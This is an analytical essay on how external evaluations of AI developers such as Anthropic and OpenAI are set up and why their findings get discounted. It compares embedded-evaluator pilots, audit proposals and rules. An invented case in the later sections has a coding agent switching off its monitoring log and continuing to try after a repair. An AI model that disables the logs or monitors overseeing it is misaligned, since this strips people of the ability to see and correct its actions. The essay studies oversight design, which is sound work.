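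A careful manager should trust a report more when an insider helped write it, even without any prejudice against outsiders, because the insider brings knowledge of the system. Greater trust in co-authored reports therefore doesn't show that managers discount outside work because of its source. Testing for that would require an insider to sign a report without contributing to it. No developer is known to have tried this, and companies' records of joint work with evaluators wouldn't separate the effect of the insider's name from the effect of their knowledge.

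METR withdrew or downgraded some objections after Anthropic gave it more information, which is the best evidence that an outside assessor's limited access can justify giving its findings less weight. This does not show that Anthropic's managers discount outside assessments for that reason, or that they gave METR's later findings more weight because METR knew more.

The evidence on motivated discounting is somewhat better. In the GPT-4o case, the testers' doubts and the trial were both weak evidence, and both came from inside the company, so a bias against outsiders can't explain why OpenAI trusted the trial more. But OpenAI also had favorable automated tests, which gave it a more legitimate reason to launch, and a single launch can't establish a pattern. There is no comparable pair of outside assessments. Testing for motivated discounting there would require a welcome and an unwelcome report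 of similar quality, from evaluators with similar access, and a record of what the developer did with each.

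## How external AI evaluation can be designed to affect decisions

Nobody knows which kind of discounting matters most at AI developers, so a system of outside evaluation has to counter every kind. Giving evaluators more access may persuade a committee that doubts their findings because they saw too little. It probably won't persuade a committee that discounts the findings because it wants to release soon, though it would remove that committee's most respectable excuse.

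| Cause of discounting | Design feature | What the feature leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders lack access, time or skill | Embedded evaluators | The developer still decides how much they see |
| Staff resist work from outside their group | Claims and thresholds agreed before testing; shared work on the evidence | The developer may agree only to easy tests |
| Accepting the finding would be costly | Written replies, escalation, publication, several evaluators, payment that doesn't depend on the result | Managers can answer every point and release anyway |

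### Access close to an employee's

Embedded evaluation of AI developers is less than a year old. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, who wrote their proposal for embedded assessments mainly at the research organization GovAI, the investigators could not query the model involved. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

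Soon after Amodei promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise, but the arrangements that followed were quite different. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk staff. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, each for a defined piece of work. One of them, Apollo Research, also has a six-person team, but it has four months and "scoped rules of access," according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of Apollo's terms.

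| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
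| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes disclosure periods among its protocols.

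The rule about conversations protects employees and OpenAI from careless quotation, but it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward remark out of a report unless Apollo can prove the point another way. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits of another of the four agreements. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This rule takes little effort to follow, and it is useful because if OpenAI later doubts the findings on the grounds that Transluce saw too little, readers will know whether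 OpenAI had refused to show it more.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive. By early December, Apollo's head of research had publicly complained that OpenAI interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training," according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. It is too early to say who is right, but an agreed scope gives an evaluator little protection if the developer can interpret it. A developer that narrows an assessment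 will also have fewer findings to discount.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic's comparison of METR's team to resident bank examiners fits how the team works better than it fits the team's powers. METR depends on Anthropic's invitation, as Gyges objected, whereas a bank examiner has a legal right of access, works for an agency that can order the bank to change, and isn't chosen by the bank. The law also provides for on-site inspection of nuclear plants and meat producers, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

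Redactions matter more for METR than for a bank examiner. Bank examiners mostly report in confidence, which works because the regulator who reads the report can act on it. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Apart from persuading the staff it works with, it has influence mainly through what it can tell the public.

### Agreeing on the test before seeing the result

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo plans to assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests can't get them to do so, that the models haven't tried to during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

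Having outsiders test claims that an organization's own engineers wrote should help against a not-invented-here attitude, because the engineers can less easily dismiss such tests as irrelevant. Agreeing with managers in advance on what would count as a failure should also help against motivated discounting, because it leaves them less room to change the standard. Neither benefit is certain, since involving organizations in producing evidence has had mixed success in getting them to use it.

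A claim also needs a numerical limit and an agreed number of failures that would refute it. Suppose the developer of the coding agent claims that the agent switches off its log in no more than 1% of tasks. The two sides agree to run 200 tasks and to treat six or more failures as refuting the claim. If the true rate is exactly 1%, six or more failures would occur by chance only about 1.6% of the time. If the true rate is 7%, the test would detect the problem more than 99% of the time. It would detect a true rate of 3% only about half the time, so a developer worried about rates that low should run more tasks. The two sides will find it much easier to agree on these numbers before they know the result.

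Developers might offer claims they are sure to pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria rather than confirm the company's chosen approach. One reasonable division would let the developer propose claims and the evaluator add others, but have the evaluator alone choose the tasks. The developer shouldn't see the tasks beforehand, since it could train the agent to pass them.

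Engineers and evaluators can still build the equipment together. Ideally, evaluators should add their test to one the developer already runs before each release, because the American city departments were much more likely to adopt a change to an existing letter than a new letter.

### Making an unwelcome finding harder to ignore

Requiring developers to answer each finding in writing is probably the simplest protection against motivated discounting. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings. The developer would then publish which recommendations it will adopt and how, and report on its progress. Accident investigators already follow up their recommendations in this way. The developer could still disagree, but an objection such as "they didn't have the full context" looks weaker if the developer has to name the missing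 context. Transluce's published terms include no requirement for OpenAI to reply to findings in writing.

Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI includes a strong provision for escalating disputes. Disagreements over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete findings without redactions, so an executive who wants to protect a launch can't keep them from the board. But somebody on the committee still has to understand the findings and be willing to stop a release.

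Charnock and colleagues also propose sending serious unresolved concerns to a government body once embedded assessments are more mature. This matters because a board may share the executives' interest in the launch, while a regulator has different interests but may know less about the model.

Publication puts outside pressure on a company if people can see enough to judge. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although these may be the company's most capable. Anthropic's October terms for METR are better, but Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study of research speed under broader terms.

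A committee of Britain's House of Commons then asked about the missing evidence. On December 4, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply either the full report or the omitted information. White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard to verify, calling this "a trade-off." There is a case for keeping training secrets out of a public report. Withholding all the omitted information from the committee is harder to defend, because Anthropic could perhaps have shared some of it in confidence, though the committee may not have kept it very secure.

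Using several evaluators can also help, depending on how the developer uses their reports. Suppose three evaluators independently run a test that misses 20% of real faults. If the model is faulty, the chance that all three miss the fault is only 0.8% (0.2³), but the chance that at least one misses it is 49% (1 − 0.8³). A developer that quotes only the most favorable report is therefore more likely to present a faulty model as clean than if it had hired one evaluator, so all three need the right to publish. The evaluators must also examine the same claim. OpenAI's four assessors mostly have separate subjects, which covers more ground but gives fewer checks on any one finding.

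### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system with 473 plants over two years.

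The researchers randomly selected 233 of the plants for the new system and left the rest to hire auditors as usual. They randomly assigned auditors to the selected plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy in these repeat measurements, known as back-checks.

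Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose them so the plants would pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from excluding dishonest auditors.

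The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the worst polluters making most of the reductions. This is the most useful result for AI evaluation because it shows that changing auditors' incentives can change what the audited companies do, as well as what the reports contain.

All the selected plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The regulator could also punish plants that broke the limit, whereas an AI developer may face no penalty for a bad assessment. A finding of "low risk" can't be re-measured the way a second inspector can re-measure a chimney's emissions, but a second team can rerun a fifth of an evaluator's tests if the developer keeps an exact copy of the model.

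Some AI evaluators have removed part of the conflict of interest found in Gujarat's pollution audits, where firms chose and paid their own auditors. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these assessments, and Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. But all three still need developers to invite them back. Assigning evaluators at random would address this dependence better than refusing payment does, but it would be hard to arrange because so few groups are qualified and a cybersecurity specialist can't replace a virologist.

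Funding could soon become a bigger issue. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture has far more staff than METR, but it makes money by helping businesses use AI. A central fund that developers had to pay into and whose managers chose the evaluators would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

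### How the main proposals differ

Charnock and colleagues organize their proposal around seven questions. Comparing their answers with Transluce's pilot shows how far practice still is from the proposal.

| Question | GovAI's recommendation | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and alignment | Alignment tests run after training |
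| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with employees who do similar work | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Once, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| What terms apply? | Agreed in advance; the developer gives reasons for refusing access | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on extra access and approves the staff |
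| What becomes public? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | A report on released models only, with broader redactions |
| Who hears about disputes? | A responsible executive, then the board, and eventually government | OpenAI's contact, executives and the board's safety committee |

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes audits that cover the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Its most distinctive idea is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper treats the first level as the best current practice and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

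A scale like this could make it harder for organizations to use a valid reason for discounting some audits against others where it doesn't apply. A committee would have a stated reason to give a first-level audit less weight, but could not use that reason to discount a second-level audit. The labels would have to be accurate, though, and a developer could still refuse the access needed for a higher level.

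The two proposals also differ somewhat on publicity. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports whose text the evaluator controls, whereas Brundage and colleagues accept shortened ones. Both want evaluations to continue as systems change, but *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a conclusion should expire automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. A conclusion about the coding agent, for example, might expire whenever the company changes the logging system.

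The AI Evaluator Forum has set minimum conditions for credible assessments, and Transluce will use the forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions of its pilot. Documenting conditions this way makes pilots easier to compare. It can improve poor conditions only if evaluators are willing to refuse to work under them, which is hard for an organization that exists to study these models.

### What developers must do and what they have promised

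Little external evaluation of AI is compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require them to use external evaluators. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act does require this of developers that sign it. With some exceptions, they must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can try to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

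The clearest US requirement is the annual third-party audit in the Illinois statute SB 315. The law also makes large developers publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor might confirm that a company has followed its framework and still think one of its models is dangerous. The developer also hires the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't make them use any.

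Companies have pledged more than these laws require. According to Anthropic, they promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill this pledge. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, which mainly shows how little the pledge requires. Amodei and Altman have separately promised employee-like access. Those promises are stronger, but the companies can change or withdraw them.

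The measures that would do most to counter motivated discounting are still proposals. No law described here requires a developer to respond to each of an evaluator's findings, or lets someone other than the developer assign the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. They model it on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

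### One finding, from the test to the release decision

An invented case shows how these features could work together. The developer of the coding agent plans to release it in three weeks. The company claims that the agent switches off its log in no more than 1% of tasks, and has agreed that six or more failures in 200 runs would refute this. An embedded evaluator runs the test on the company's real logging system and finds 14 failures.

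The evaluator sends the 14 transcripts to the engineers the same day. The engineers find that in three of the runs a maintenance program, not the agent, had switched off the log. The evaluator checks, agrees and corrects the report. The verdict stands because the remaining 11 failures are still well over the limit. Without an agreed limit, the company might have spent a week arguing that three mistakes made the whole test unreliable.

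The responsible executive has five working days to reply in writing. She accepts that the fault is real but calls it minor, because a second monitor would detect any harmful action. The evaluator replies that the second monitor reads the same log as the first. The objection is specific enough that the engineers can confirm it in an hour.

They then move the log to a place where the agent has no permission to change it. The evaluator repeats the test and finds no failures in 200 runs, but a true failure rate as high as 1.5% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. After another 100 clean runs, the highest failure rate that would pass this often is 1%. The agent still tried to switch off the log in nine of the 300 runs, according to the transcripts, so the repair protected the log but did not change what the agent tries to do.

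The members of the release committee write down their estimates of the risk before and after reading the evaluator's report. They decide to release the agent on Monday to customers who use it on the company's servers, where the log is safe. They postpone the version that customers run on their own computers, because some customers will give the agent more permissions than they should. The evaluator thinks the attempts are a reason to postpone both versions and takes this to the board's safety committee, which has the full report. The board sides with the release committee and records why.

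The evaluator publishes the original result, the three corrected runs, the repair, the remaining attempts and the disagreement. The company redacts only the agent's commands. The evaluator didn't get everything it wanted, but the finding changed a document, a safeguard and part of a decision, and readers can judge whether the rest was reasonable.

### Being close without being captured

In this example, the evaluator needed the engineers' help to find the three mistaken runs and to test the real log. After working with them for a year, the evaluator might find it unpleasant to tell the board that the engineers were wrong. The dispute over METR's independence is partly about this problem, which better access will probably make worse.

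Goodfire, the fourth of OpenAI's assessors, is unusually close to the company. It studies the internal workings of models, and its findings will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. This could lead to more repairs than any public report would. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a firm that a developer might one day buy is still better suited to helping the developer's engineers than to certifying that they have succeeded.

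Two teams could share the evaluation. A resident team could work with the engineers and write the main report, while a second team, chosen by somebody other than the developer, reruns a random sample of the tests from outside. The second team would know less about the company, but it would need only enough access to repeat those tests. This arrangement copies the back-checks in Gujarat and would make it riskier for the resident team to soften a result. However, more people would learn the developer's secrets, and somebody would have to pay for some of the work twice.

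Rules about who works on an evaluation can also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes waiting periods for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, and OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. OpenAI's right to approve each member of Transluce's team lets it screen for security problems and conflicts of interest, but a developer could also use such a right to keep out a known critic. Evaluators could publish how many people the developer rejected, with its reasons where privacy allows.

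The best compromise is probably to give evaluators close access to the evidence but give the developer no influence over their conclusions. This won't stop friendship or gratitude from affecting evaluators' judgment. But an evaluator who never meets the engineers would often misinterpret the log, and the developer would then be right to discount the report.

### Records that would make discounting measurable

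For anyone to tell whether the developer discounts outside findings, the regime would also have to keep the same records for reports from the developer's own staff, invited evaluators and uninvited outsiders.

| What to record for each finding | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Who reported it, and whether insiders knew of it already | Whether the source matters |
| The reporter's access, time and relevant skills | How much discounting is justified |
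| Severity, graded by someone who doesn't know the source | Whether the faults are comparable |
| Whether the result was welcome, including all clean reports | Whether only bad news loses weight |
| Requests for access that the developer refused | Whether the developer caused the weakness it complains of |
| Dates of the report, the reply, the repair and the retest | Whether outsiders wait longer |
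| Place in the queue for repairs | Whether bias appears when faults compete for engineers' time |
| The committee's estimates before and after reading, and its decision | How much weight the finding got |

These estimates would make it possible to calculate how much weight a committee gives an evaluator's judgment, as psychologists do in studies of advice. If the committee starts at 10%, the evaluator says 60% and the committee ends at 40%, the weight is 0.69 on a log-odds scale. One such figure means little on its own, but if reports from staff with the same access and skill received an average weight of 0.9, the difference would need explaining.

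A large bias in repairs could be detected from a fairly small number of faults. Suppose a developer repairs 95% of the serious faults its own staff report and 70% of equally serious ones reported by outsiders. About 35 faults from each group would reveal the difference four times out of five. If the true rates were 90% and 80%, it would take about 200 from each group, which might mean combining the records of several developers. They could do this without publishing the details of any fault, by giving their records to someone they all trusted to do the counting.
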